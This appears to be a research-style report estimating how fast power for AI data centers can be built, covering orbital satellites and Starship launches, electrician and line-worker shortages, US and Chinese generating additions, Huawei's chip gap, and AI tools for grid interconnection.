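A gigawatt would take about 8,300 AI1 satellites. SpaceX already has more than 11,000 satellites in orbit, so it could probably manage these safely. The million satellites it has asked the FCC to approve would be much riskier. Gregory Radisic, a space lawyer, told Newsweek that even a very small failure rate could leave thousands of dead objects in orbit. If 1% failed, 10,000 would be dead. For comparison, Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026) counted 16,910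 satellites of all kinds in February. Collisions could then create fragments that hit other satellites. The FCC says the plan complies with its debris rules. Air drag pulls dead satellites down from the lowest orbits within a few years, but it can take decades or longer from higher ones.

Satellites burn up when they reenter the atmosphere and leave fine particles of aluminum oxide. Van Berkel cites a simulation by US government scientists in which 10,000 tonnes of reentering satellites a year changed temperatures in the upper atmosphere by about 1.5°C and affected the ozone hole. Replacing 5 GW of satellites every five years would reach that tonnage, even at Musk's target mass. SpaceX asked to dispose of some satellites in other ways, but the FCC has put off that decision.

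### Rockets and satellite factories become the limit

Putting data centers in orbit avoids the wait for turbines and transformers, but requires waiting for rockets. According to van Berkel, SpaceX launched 12 to 16 Falcon 9s a month in 2025. At about 17 tonnes each, they carried nearly 3,000 tonnes that year, most of it Starlink satellites. Launching a gigawatt of data centers would take the whole fleet three to ten years. Dina (2026) reported in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* that Falcon 9 will retire in 2028, which makes it hard for Starcloud to book later launches.

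The plans therefore depend on Starship, which has made only 15 flights since April 2023. On the latest flight, in November 2026, SpaceX caught the upper stage for the first time but did not recover the booster. SpaceX will have to reuse both routinely to bring launch costs near $200 per kilogram.

Suppose Starship makes 25 working flights in 2027, which would be a huge jump. Falcon launches grew about 45% a year between 2020 and 2025:

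| Year | Flights if they grow 45% a year | Flights if they double yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25 | 25 |
| 2028 | 36 | 50 |
| 2029 | 53 | 100 |
| 2030 | 76 | 200 |
| 2031 | 110 | 400 |

SpaceX has planned to fit about 60 Starlink V3 satellites on each Starship. If AI1 satellites are a similar size, launching a gigawatt of them would take 140 flights. If half of all flights from 2028 carried AI satellites, SpaceX would reach a gigawatt around the end of 2031 at the slower launch rate, or in the second half of 2030 if flights doubled every year.

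The satellite factory would have to grow as well. SpaceX launched about 3,000 Starlink satellites in 2025, with around 100 square meters of solar panels each, or 0.3 square kilometers in total. Generating a gigawatt would take at least eight times that area. The world's factories make more than enough silicon cells, but SpaceX would still have to turn them into lightweight panels that fold up for launch and survive radiation.

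Orbital capacity could eventually grow faster than power on the ground, because neither rockets nor satellites need a new site for each gigawatt. But on the slower trend, AI will add 55 GW in 2027, and launching that much at Musk's target mass would take 2,750 full Starships, or seven to eight a day.

### When a gigawatt could be in orbit

The first 100 MW needs about 830 AI1 satellites, which would take about 14 Starship flights carrying 60 each. SpaceX will probably want to watch its first few satellites for some months before it builds hundreds. Any other company would also have to buy launches from SpaceX or wait for Blue Origin to fly more often.

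| Who builds it | First 100 MW | Full gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 2029 (range late 2028 to 2031) | 2032 (range late 2030 to 2036 or later) |
| Another company | 2031 (range 2030–2034) | 2035 (range 2032 or later) |

A gigawatt in orbit is therefore plausible in late 2030 at the earliest, and only if Starship becomes reliable in 2027 and its flights then double every year. A mix of gas machines could power the example campus more than a year earlier, and the campus could train models as well as run them.

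## Finding enough electricians and line workers

Every ground-based way of powering a campus needs skilled workers to install it. Even turbines and transformers that arrive on time will sit idle if no one is free to connect them. An AI company can usually staff a single campus by paying more than other builders, but that doesn't help the industry as a whole unless the number of trained workers grows.

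### The trades and their training

| Trade | Work on a power project | Time to train |
|---|---|---|
| Electrician | Wires buildings, generators and switchgear | 4–5 years |
| Line worker | Builds and repairs power lines | 3–4 years |
| Substation technician | Installs and tests large transformers, breakers and protective relays | 3–5 years |
| Pipe welder | Joins gas, steam and cooling pipes | Months for simple joints, 4–5 years for the full trade |
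| Power engineer | Designs the electrical system and checks how it handles faults | 4-year degree, then about 4 years of work for a license |

The times for electricians and line workers come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics job profiles *Electricians* and *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers*. The other times are typical values.

Apprentice electricians do useful work while they learn. They get about 2,000 hours of paid work a year, plus some classes. At a union training center near Washington, fourth-year apprentices are in class only about two days a month (Hsu 2026, *Union electricians welcome data center boom*).

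Most states require electricians to pass a test and hold a license. A four-year apprenticeship is 8,000 hours of work, which someone working 60 hours a week could finish in two years and eight months. States that count hours won't issue a license any sooner, however quickly the person learns. Until then, apprentices have to work under a licensed electrician, and many states limit how many apprentices one electrician can supervise. Federal safety rules also keep untrained workers away from exposed live equipment.

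These rules slow hiring, but they help prevent dangerous failures. A badly tightened joint can overheat and arc weeks after a building opens. Pipe welders have to pass a test weld for each type of joint because a leak of gas or high-pressure steam can kill people.

### How much labor a gigawatt takes

The best-documented site is the 1.2 GW campus in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle runs AI chips for OpenAI. *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene* (Souders, 2026) reports that crews had worked nearly 20 million hours there by June 2026. Four of the eight buildings were running by then, and the other four still needed fitting out, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. If the work was three-quarters done, the whole campus would take about 27 million hours. Scaling that down to the example campus gives 22–25 million hours, or roughly 12,000 worker-years of 2,000 hours each. The total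 probably leaves out the utility's own line crews.

Estimates of peak headcount vary more. The developers planned for nearly 5,000 workers at Abilene, according to Converge Digest, while Souders says up to 9,000. Oracle told Chow (2026, *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs*) that about 8,000 people had worked on the site in total, so 9,000 may be too high for any single day. A 1.4 GW campus in nearby Shackelford County is expected to employ more than 5,000 people in construction and operations, according to Construction Owners. ThinkSet, a consultancy's magazine, puts the peak for the larger projects at up to 4,000.

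Chmura cites a much lower estimate of 0.7–2.0 workers per megawatt, or at most 2,000 for a gigawatt. Even 2,000 people working for three years would supply only 6,000 worker-years, half the 12,000 calculated from Abilene's hours. The estimate is probably lower because it is based on simpler buildings or on campuses built in stages. If the example campus takes two years and crews work 60-hour weeks, it needs 4,000 people on average and perhaps 6,000 at the peak.

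About 30% of this labor is probably electrical. Rosendin, the main electrical contractor at Abilene, had about 1,800 workers there at its peak (Bernstein 2026, *Crusoe Energy’s West Texas Data Center Projects Showcase Speed, Scale, and Collaboration*), or 20–36% of a total peak workforce of 5,000–9,000. Fortune (2026) reports a union estimate that electrical work makes up 45–70% of construction costs, but much of that money goes to equipment rather than labor.

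### Comparing this with the US workforce

The United States had 821,000 electricians in 2025, including apprentices.

| New campuses in one year | Worker-years, all trades | Electrical worker-years | Compared with all US electricians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 12,000 | 3,600 | 0.4% |
| 10 GW | 120,000 | 36,000 | 4% |
| 30 GW | 360,000 | 108,000 | 13% |
| 55 GW | 660,000 | 198,000 | 24% |
| 430 GW | 5.2 million | 1.5 million | 190% |

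The last two rows show the world's growth in 2027 on the slower trend and in the tenfold case, as if all of it took place in the United States. The tenfold case would require nearly twice as many electricians as the country has.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of electricians will grow by less than 1% a year, adding 75,900 by 2035. Ten years of that growth would supply enough electricians to build about 21 GW of campuses a year, if they all worked only on those campuses. The bureau warns in *Employment Projections* (2026) that long-term forecasts are uncertain and that it adjusts for new technologies conservatively, so a boom could draw in more people than projected.

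The agency also expects 72,700 openings for electricians each year, nearly ten times the net growth. Fortune reports that about 20,000 electricians retire annually. *高薪抢工，美国数据中心建设告急* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 金融时报, reports that about a fifth of US electricians are over 55. If those 164,000 people retire over ten years, about 16,000 will leave each year, which is roughly consistent with Fortune's figure. Subtracting retirements and growth leaves about 45,000 openings a year, mostly from people moving to other occupations. Persuading a third of these people to stay would add 15,000 electricians a year, twice the projected growth, without training anyone. An apprentice who starts in January 2027 won't qualify until 2031 or 2032.

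Line workers are much scarcer than electricians. There were 127,400 in 2024, and nearly half worked for utilities, which need them for repairs and storms. Only about 38,000 worked for companies that build utility systems. A campus that needs a long new power line has to compete for these workers, while an off-grid campus can largely avoid that competition.

### Is the shortage delaying projects?

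In AGC's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026), a yearly survey by the Associated General Contractors of America, 42% of firms reported that a lack of workers had delayed projects, while 29% reported delays from waits for electrical equipment. Of the firms trying to hire electricians, 81% were having difficulty. Firms that build data centers named the availability of workers or subcontractors as their most common challenge. EnergyNow (2026) reports persistent worker shortages from Virginia to Georgia, where power plants and data centers are being built at the same time.

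The same survey also has evidence of slack. Over the past year, 37% of firms cut their workforce by at least 5%, while 34% expanded it by that much, and 55% had seen a project other than a data center canceled, postponed or scaled back. The share reporting delays from worker shortages fell from 45% a year earlier. AGC lobbies for training money and work visas, so it has a reason to emphasize shortages.

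Forecasts for the whole construction industry are less useful here. Another trade group, Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC), estimated that the industry needed 349,000 more workers in 2026, and Deloitte gives 456,000 for 2027. More than half of those needed in 2027 would replace retirees, and most of the workers in both estimates would never work on a data center.

Abilene is the most direct test of whether AI data center projects can find enough workers, and the project there did. Rosendin brought in crews from 37 states, and the site went from 206 MW of IT power in December 2025 to 824 MW by November 2026. The last buildings opened about four months later than planned, but it isn't clear that a lack of workers was the reason. Other builders in town had worse delays. Small contractors told The Texas Tribune that they were postponing projects or paying to train new electricians themselves.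 So far, the shortage has mostly raised costs for AI companies and slowed other builders.

### Higher pay and longer hours

Higher pay can attract workers within weeks. Scotty Wristen, who owns an electrical firm in Abilene, told The Texas Tribune that he pays $20 an hour and lost five workers to data centers that pay $35. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *一天挖走42名电工、开出三倍高薪* (2026) relays his later claims to CNBC that another firm lost 42 workers in a day and that data centers pay at least three times what he can. The pay claim is plausible with overtime. A 60-hour week at $35 an hour, with time and a half after 40 hours, pays $2,450, about three times the $800 for a 40-hour week at $20.

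The usual pay gap is smaller. On one hiring platform, workers earned $39.33 an hour on data centers, 32% more than the $29.80 they earned on other projects, according to Fortune (2025).

AI companies can afford to pay much higher wages. At $40 an hour, the example campus's 24 million hours of labor cost just under $1 billion. Doubling everyone's pay would cost as much as leaving the AI hardware idle for ten weeks, and doubling only the electricians' pay would cost as much as leaving it idle for three.

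But most of the workers hired this way come from other projects. According to IBEW's *The DATA CENTER Surge*, one local of the electricians' union has 500 members, nearly all of whom already have work if they want it; the local needs another 1,000 or 2,000 electricians for five to ten years of data center jobs. Members travelling from other locals can fill the gap only while work is slower elsewhere.

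Electricians and line workers who go from 40 to 60 hours a week supply 50% more labor, at least until they tire. A union electrician told Chow that 60-hour weeks are now common on data center jobs, so the industry is already using much of this extra labor. Workers at Abilene complained of rushed work and poor conditions in the heat, and three suffered leg fractures in 2025. Oracle disputes the complaints and says the site's injury rate is about 2.5 times lower than the industry norm, but it declined to give Chow the underlying data.

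### Training people for narrower tasks

A new worker can learn in weeks or a few months to pull cable, mount cable trays or bolt down cabinets. Licensed electricians can then concentrate on connecting, testing and switching on the equipment. If helpers took over half of the electrical hours, the example campus would need 1,800 worker-years from trained electricians instead of 3,600. State rules on supervision may not allow that many helpers, and some of the work at Abilene was probably already divided this way.

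Technology companies are paying for more training. Meta is putting $115 million into a program with ABC, and Google has given $50 million. If a short course costs $10,000 per person, that money could train about 16,500 people. Many won't stay, since 83% of the firms in AGC's survey lose some new field workers within 90 days. ABC's chief economist, Anirban Basu, thinks efforts to train people faster have helped but demand still exceeds supply.

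States can also recognize each other's licenses, which lets a qualified electrician from elsewhere start work without a new exam. This is quick, but like higher pay, it moves existing electricians rather than adding new ones.

### Moving the work into factories

In prefabrication, factory workers mount switchgear, batteries and cables inside a steel room or on a frame called a skid, test everything and send it by truck. Crews on site set the room or skid on a foundation and connect the cables at each end. Work goes faster indoors, where people repeat the same tasks and have their tools and parts at hand. The factory can also be in a city with plenty of workers, instead of a smaller one like Abilene.

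A Rosendin subsidiary prefabricated 60% of Abilene's electrical infrastructure. Bernstein reports that this dramatically reduced on-site labor but gives no figure. If prefabrication halves the site hours for the equipment it covers, covering 60% of the equipment saves 30% of the electrical hours, and covering 90% saves 45%. Abilene's hours already include the 30% saving, so going from 60% to 90% would cut the example campus's electrical labor by about another fifth, to roughly 2,800 worker-years.

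Existing factories can add shifts within months, while a new one might take a year or more. The company has to settle its design early, because changing a finished module is slow. Prefabrication also doesn't shorten the wait for the breakers and switchgear that go inside the modules.

The number of electricians a project needs also depends on its power source. Fuel cells and small engines arrive largely assembled, so they need less work on site. A solar campus needs large crews to install its panels, but most of these workers take much less time to train than electricians do.

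### Immigration

Foreign workers could add to the total supply, and AGC (2026) calls for more temporary visas for construction. The main US visa for temporary work outside farming has a basic limit of 66,000 a year across all industries. Raising that limit would take a political decision, and recruitment and paperwork would then take months. Foreign electricians would still need state licenses but could work under supervision until they got them.

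Immigration policy is making the shortage worse. In AGC's survey, 12% of firms said that workers had left or stayed away because of actual or rumored immigration raids, and 16% had subcontractors who lost workers. A superintendent in Mobile, Alabama, expected such losses to delay a $20 million recreation center by three weeks (Rogelberg, 2026, *America is suffering a shortage of construction workers*). However, 71% of firms in the survey reported no impact.

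### AI guidance on site

Until robots can do the physical work, AI can help the people who do it. An electrician's helper could photograph a finished cabinet and have a model compare it with the drawing, to catch mistakes before the electrician inspects it. The model could also explain the next step or look up the electrical code. A photo can't show whether a bolt is tight enough, so the helper would also need a wrench that records torque.

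Measurements of how much labor AI saves on construction sites are hard to find. Contractors in AGC's survey expect AI to help their firms most with office work such as bidding (67%), reviewing documents (66%) and scheduling (62%). Better scheduling would still save labor on site if it kept crews from waiting for parts. If less experienced workers do half of the electrical hours and AI guidance makes them 20% faster, total electrical labor falls by about 8%. The tools could spread within months because they need little more than phones and software. The gain would be larger if states let AI-guided helpers work with less supervision, but regulators will probably want years of safety records first.

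### What the example campus should plan for

The company should hire its electrical contractor before it orders the last of its equipment. Abilene's building team formed about five months before work started. If the company forms its team in early 2027, crews could start that summer. The first 100 MW requires about 360 worker-years of electrical work, or 480 people working 60-hour weeks for six months. A large contractor can supply that many workers.

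With a four-month delay like Abilene's, a campus powered by a mix of gas machines would reach its full gigawatt in mid-2029 instead of early 2029. The risk is greater in a region with several such projects, because they would all need the most electricians at about the same time.

If data center developers hired a tenth of the country's electricians and had them work 60-hour weeks, they could build about 34 GW a year, or perhaps twice that if helpers did half of the electrical work. Other construction would have a tenth fewer electricians, and new transmission lines would still depend on the much smaller pool of line workers.

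## What the United States and China can build at present rates

The United States added 53 GW of generating capacity in 2025, more than in any year since 2002, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). China added roughly ten times as much. Official Chinese statistics give about 540 GW, not counting batteries, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) puts the additions at more than three times France's entire capacity. More than half of the new capacity in both countries was solar, so these totals overstate how many data centers it could power.

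### What the new plants are worth

Grid operators rate each kind of plant by how much of its capacity they can rely on when the grid is most strained. CSIS lists PJM's ratings: 13% for solar, 34% for wind, 78% for gas, 84% for coal and 95% for nuclear. Gas scores below nuclear because winter storms can interrupt its fuel supply. If batteries count for about 50%, and China's mix of new hydro and nuclear plants for 60%, the 2025 additions come to:

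| Source | US, added | US, firm | China, added | China, firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 27 GW | 3.5 GW | 315 GW | 41 GW |
| Wind | 5.5 GW | 2 GW | 120 GW | 41 GW |
| Coal and gas | 5 GW | 4 GW | 90 GW | 75 GW |
| Hydro and nuclear | Almost none | Almost none | 15 GW | 9 GW |
| Batteries | 15 GW | 7.5 GW | 60 GW | 30 GW |
| Total | 53 GW | 17 GW | 600 GW | 196 GW |

The US figures for wind and gas are estimates, based partly on the January–October totals in GreenTech Lead's *Renewables and Battery Storage to Deliver 100% of New US Power Capacity*. The Chinese figures are rounded, and PJM's ratings fit China's grid only roughly. Even so, China's lead is still about elevenfold after the correction, because China is building coal plants as well as solar. The gap in average output is similar, with the plants added in 2025 able to produce about 13 GW in the United States and 155 GW in China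 if they run as much as weather and maintenance allow.

US developers planned to add 86 GW of capacity in 2026, including 43 GW of solar, 24 GW of batteries, 12 GW of wind and 6 GW of gas. By July, S&P Global's *What Are the Key Trends Shaping the US Grid in 2026?* (2026) forecast over 90 GW. Developers tend to build less than they plan. EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity will come from* (2025) listed 64 GW of planned additions for 2025, and developers finished 83% of that. If they finish the same share of the 86 GW, they will add about 22 GW of firm power. Retirements of old coal and gas plants will remove perhaps 7 GW, leaving a net gain of about 15 GW.

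Batteries make up about 10 GW of that, and they can cover an evening peak but not a three-day winter storm. Without them, the net gain is only about 5 GW. But the new plants would produce around 17 GW on average, enough for 24 GW of data centers running at 70% of capacity. The United States is short of power only when the grid is most strained, so flexible load could help a lot.

### Why China builds faster

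China's electricity use has grown almost every year for decades, so its builders, equipment makers and line crews have had steady work. US consumption has hardly grown since 2007, according to CSIS. Epoch AI argues that this slow growth is a poor guide to how fast the United States could build, because inflation-adjusted electricity prices there also stayed about level over the past twenty years. Prices should have risen if customers had wanted much more power than builders could supply. The country has also built faster before, adding over 220 GW between 2001 and 2005, mostly gas plants, or about 34 GW of firm power a year.

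State planning lets China build power plants before there is demand for their power. China's five-year plan for 2026–2030 calls for another 1,500 GW of capacity, two-thirds of it renewable, according to Yew and Wen. That 300 GW a year is well below the 2025 pace, but China often beats such targets. It reached its 2030 goal for wind and solar in 2024. State-owned companies can also accept low returns on plants that stand idle much of the time. China's coal plants produce only about half of what they could over a year, which is expensive but leaves the grid with a lot of spare energy.

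Two state-owned companies run nearly all of China's grid, so the same planners can schedule a power plant and the line that carries its output. The companies have built dozens of lines at 800,000 volts or more, many of which carry several gigawatts each from the deserts and coalfields of the north and west to eastern cities. A long US line may need permission from several states and many landowners. Epoch AI mentions lines that need approval from 1,700. Yew and Wen cite an International Energy Agency estimate that building a line takes four to eight years in advanced economies.

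China also makes its own transformers, turbines and switchgear, along with most of the world's solar panels and batteries. The United States buys some of its transformers from China.

### Where Chinese data centers still struggle

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 GW of data centers of all kinds in China, compared with 56 GW in the United States at the end of 2026. At full load, China's data centers would use about 2% of the country's electricity, while those in the United States would use 11% of US electricity.

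China's cheapest power is far from most of its users. A government program called Eastern Data, Western Compute steers new data centers to inland regions with plenty of wind, sun and coal. Distance matters little for training models, but it slows services that have to answer users quickly. Specialist staff are also harder to find inland.

Some buildings also can't cool AI chips. At Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, for example, a whole zone has so few cooling towers that it probably holds no powerful AI chips, based on satellite images studied in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026).

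Any national vacancy rate for Chinese data centers is doubtful because published estimates of the country's total capacity differ by a factor of 15. Many reports describe the data centers as half empty, which Everlyn and colleagues call a lazy assumption. For the Horinger area, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses a reported rack occupancy of about 76%.

### Is electricity the limit on American AI?

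CSIS argues that electricity supply limits US computing more than chips or anything else does. US generating capacity grew by 172 GW after 2010, but wind and solar farms replaced coal plants, so firm capacity, which is available whenever it is needed, stagnated and may have shrunk. Utilities also have to replace retiring coal plants before they can give new capacity to data centers. CSIS wrote in 2025 that the largest cloud companies couldn't get enough electricity to run the chips they already had.

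Yew and Wen report that OpenAI warns the United States can't keep its lead in AI if its "electron gap" with China persists, and that Elon Musk calls electricity the key constraint on AI. OpenAI and Musk know their own projects well, but they would also benefit from the faster permits and new power plants they are asking for.

Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power would probably add months, not years, to construction times. It expected US AI data centers to need 30–80 GW by 2030, assumed 100 GW to be safe, and then looked for ways to supply that much.

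**Gas.** Epoch AI found that GE Vernova and Siemens Energy alone plan to produce more than 200 GW of turbines worldwide by 2030, but it did not know what share would go to AI. Turbine makers should ship about 210 GW in 2027–2029, early enough to be running by the end of 2030. If US data centers get 15–30% of these turbines, and 78% of their capacity counts as firm, they gain 25–50 GW. Most of this capacity has yet to appear on the US grid, since developers planned only 6 GW of new gas plants for 2026.

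**Solar.** Epoch AI assumed that the United States would keep installing 40 GW of solar a year, or 200 GW over five years. Counting 5 GW of solar for each gigawatt of data centers, it estimated that this could power 40 GW of data centers. The pace looks realistic, but the estimate assumes that all the new solar power goes to AI. If data centers get a quarter to half of it, the figure falls to 10–20 GW.

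**Flexible load.** The Duke University study found room for 76–126 GW of flexible load, which makes this the largest item in the total. Few data centers have non-firm connections so far. Using a quarter to two-thirds of the lower figure by 2030 would provide 20–50 GW.

| Source of power for US AI | Epoch AI's figure | More cautious estimate for 2027–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | Over 200 GW worldwide, AI's share unknown | 25–50 GW |
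| Solar | 40 GW | 10–20 GW |
| Flexible load | 76–126 GW | 20–50 GW |
| Engines and fuel cells | No figure | 10–15 GW |
| Nuclear restarts and upgrades, geothermal | Little by 2030 | 2–5 GW |
| Total | Over 100 GW | 67–140 GW |

Engines and fuel cells make up perhaps half of the 22–32 GW of on-site power that one forecast expects in North America by 2030. Keeping old coal plants open would also help. In 2023, forecasters expected 70–100 GW of coal capacity to retire by 2035, according to CSIS, and many owners have since postponed closures. But 70% of the fleet is at least 40 years old, so keeping it open would help only temporarily.

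US AI data centers already have perhaps 30–40 GW, so under the cautious estimate they would have roughly 100–180 GW by the end of 2030. Epoch AI's figure of 100 GW is therefore achievable, although the low end of the range only just reaches it.

### Delayed projects

Several widely quoted reports claim that up to half of the data centers planned for 2026 will be late. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world’s data centers may be delayed* (2026) traces the claim to Sightline Climate, which tracked 140 projects worldwide totaling at least 16 GW. Only 5 GW was under construction in February. The rest showed no sign of construction, although a data center typically takes 12–18 months to build, as Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) noted. In July, Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 could be* (2026) reported the same figures from a firm called Currence.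 The matching figures suggest that both reports use the same data, so the second adds little independent support.

In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reject the claim that half of that capacity has been canceled. They count more than 5 GW under construction by the two largest cloud companies alone, and say most of the late projects were only announcements by inexperienced developers, often without financing or equipment orders. Over six months, their own forecast of what the big cloud companies would build by the end of 2026 changed by about 1%. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells these forecasts, but they give plenty of detail on individual sites.

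Power caused only some of the documented delays. A developer in New Jersey promised 50 MW in four months and took ten or eleven, mainly because suppliers were late and the cooling equipment took longer to install than expected. Power did delay Project Jupiter. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their forecast for its first power to 2029 because it lacked a gas pipeline, though other SemiAnalysis analysts were more optimistic by September.

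The outlook for 2027 is worse. The research firm IIR Energy expected 37 GW of US data centers to open that year, but developers had not begun clearing land for about 20 GW of it by August 4, 2026, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying* (2026). SynMax, which also tracks these projects, expects a little over 20 GW to open and considers access to electricity the biggest obstacle. If 22 GW opens in 2027 and building continues at that pace, the remaining 15 GW will take eight more months.

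Projects that developers canceled purely for lack of power are harder to find. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, also blames local opposition and shortages of skilled workers and equipment. Politics could become a larger obstacle. Wilden (2026), in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*, reports an estimate that the November midterm elections put 191 GW of planned data centers at new risk.

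### Chips waiting for power

Amazon is the best recent example of a company with chips it can't power. *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?* (SecurityDog, 2026) summarizes a Business Insider report that some Amazon data centers have space for more racks but not enough power to run them. Amazon is taking delivery early anyway, because Nvidia's racks are scarce and might otherwise go to another buyer. According to an internal email, Amazon expected about $5 billion of racks in August and $3 billion a month after that. Amazon confirms that it stores finished hardware near its sites, but says this is normal and denies that it lacks a plan to install it.

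At $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, $5 billion buys about 190 MW of servers and networks, less than 1% of the world's AI capacity. Some of these racks may sit idle for only a few weeks. A company that hoards racks for fear of losing them evidently doesn't find them easy to buy, though TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) concludes more broadly that chips are easy to buy and power is not.

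### Months or years?

The evidence from 2026 fits Epoch AI's prediction of months, at least for well-funded companies. But its calculation depends on how much power AI will need, and the assumption of 100 GW no longer looks generous. Epoch AI's projection for 2030 had risen to 100 GW by July 2026, and chip sales suggest a higher figure. If AI grows on the slower trend and the United States hosts 70% of it, US demand will reach about 80 GW at the end of 2027, pass 100 GW in spring 2028 and pass 180 GW a year later.

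On the cautious estimate, supply would not reach 100–180 GW until the end of 2030, about two or three years behind that demand. Electricity would then be the main limit, as CSIS argues, provided chip factories could keep up with the trend. Waiting for power probably delays the industry by months today, and by 2030 the delay could be years.

### Why China's power has not become computing power

Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centers, but Cottier and Bye estimate that it has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. They measured the cooling equipment in satellite images to work out how much heat it could remove. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power, and moving fans and water vapor suggested that three of them were running. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's chip sales, with a four-month lag, to estimate which chips were inside.

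The site holds an estimated 105,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. A 910C has about 76% of the computing power of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a common unit. The whole site therefore has about as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The top of that range is only about 12% of Colossus 2's computing power.

Epoch AI estimates that the working part of Horinger has 170 MW of IT power, about a seventh of Colossus 2's. Colossus 2 also gets nearly twice as much computing from each megawatt. Together, these differences explain the 14-fold gap in total computing, with the amount of hardware contributing more than its efficiency.

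Horinger has also grown slowly for a site with plenty of power. Builders started clearing land in October 2023, and 34 months later the campus had 170 MW. Colossus 2 passed 1 GW of facility power in 16 months. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 351 MW in early 2028.

Chips explain much of this. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Together they would match about 690,000 H100s, only three-fifths of Colossus 2. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. US export controls keep Huawei from buying the best manufacturing equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip.

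China is expanding memory production, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But by then Nvidia will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei, so Huawei's total computing output would be about 1% of Nvidia's. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would still reach only about 11%.

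### If China had enough chips

Imports could change this far sooner than Huawei can. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, considers a case in which the United States sells China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026. That would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029. The chips would need about 5 GW of facility power, and China added that much firm power every nine or ten days in 2025.

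China could also power a much larger supply of AI chips. On the slower trend, the United States would add about 38 GW of AI data centers in 2027, equal to a fifth of the firm power that China added in 2025. If China used chips that did half as much computing per watt, it would need 76 GW to match the computing in those data centers, or about two-fifths of that addition. China could therefore make up for inefficient chips by running more of them, if it had enough.

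The next bottleneck would probably be the buildings. The ones at Horinger take about two years from the start of shell construction to full operation, though Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese builders can finish 100 MW in 12 months. Chinese companies could build many sites at once, and they would spend less time than their US rivals waiting for turbines or transformers. But if a takeoff starts in 2027, China will probably have far more spare power than its chips can use.

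## How much AI could speed up the building

The cautious estimate puts US power supply two or three years behind AI demand by 2030. AI could help close that gap by speeding up power projects and making factories more productive. So far it has mostly sped up paperwork, while the longest waits are for equipment and construction.

### Thinking work and physical work

A power project involves thinking work, such as grid studies, engineering design, permits and purchasing. It also involves physical work, which means making, shipping, installing and testing the equipment. AI can already do a good deal of the thinking work but very little of the physical work. If the steps follow one after another, the project takes:

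new time = thinking time ÷ speedup + physical time

Suppose a plant takes 60 months, including 24 months of thinking work. If AI does that work ten times faster, it takes 2.4 months and the whole project takes about 38. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law:

total speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. With p = 0.4 and s = 10, the project goes only 1.6 times as fast.

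| Thinking work | Physical work | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Present speed | Present speed | 60 months |
| 10 times faster | Present speed | 38 months |
| 100 times faster | Present speed | 36 months |
| Present speed | Twice as fast | 42 months |
| 10 times faster | Twice as fast | 20 months |

Doubling the speed of the physical work saves 18 months, while raising the speedup of the thinking work from tenfold to a hundredfold saves only two.

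The formula overstates the gain when steps overlap. If a company orders a turbine on the first day and waits four years for it, getting the permit in two months instead of two years saves no time. Some waits also involve hardly any work. A 30-day public comment period lasts 30 days even if AI reads every comment within a minute. But better thinking can shorten the physical work. If a model finds two pipes that would collide in a drawing, engineers can fix the design before the crew installs them.

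### What AI has done so far

The clearest time saving comes from HyperQ, a tool that Google's sister project Tapestry built for the grid operator PJM. HyperQ reads applications from new power plants, checks them against PJM's requirements and flags errors. Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog* reports that this takes minutes instead of the usual weeks, even for 6,000-page applications.

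HyperQ's effect on the whole process is still unclear. In April, PJM (2026) expected the tool to shorten its studies and described it as picking out sections of documents for further review. PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026) came out on August 3, 14 weeks after the April 27 application deadline, so acceptance evidently takes much longer than the minutes needed to check a file. PJM was still evaluating the tool's impact at that point.

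PJM has also automated report writing, the drafting of agreements, and parts of the studies themselves, according to the American Public Power Association. This could save more time than HyperQ does. But PJM also changed its rules in 2023 to favor projects that are likely to be built, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement comes from software.

Outside evidence is mixed. *Grid operators making 'significant progress' on generator interconnection reform* (Howland, 2026) reported that Advanced Energy United, a trade group for clean energy companies, saw progress on reform in June but no evidence yet that grid operators were processing interconnection requests faster. In December, Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reported that PJM and the utility Duke Energy were successfully using AI to streamline parts of the process.

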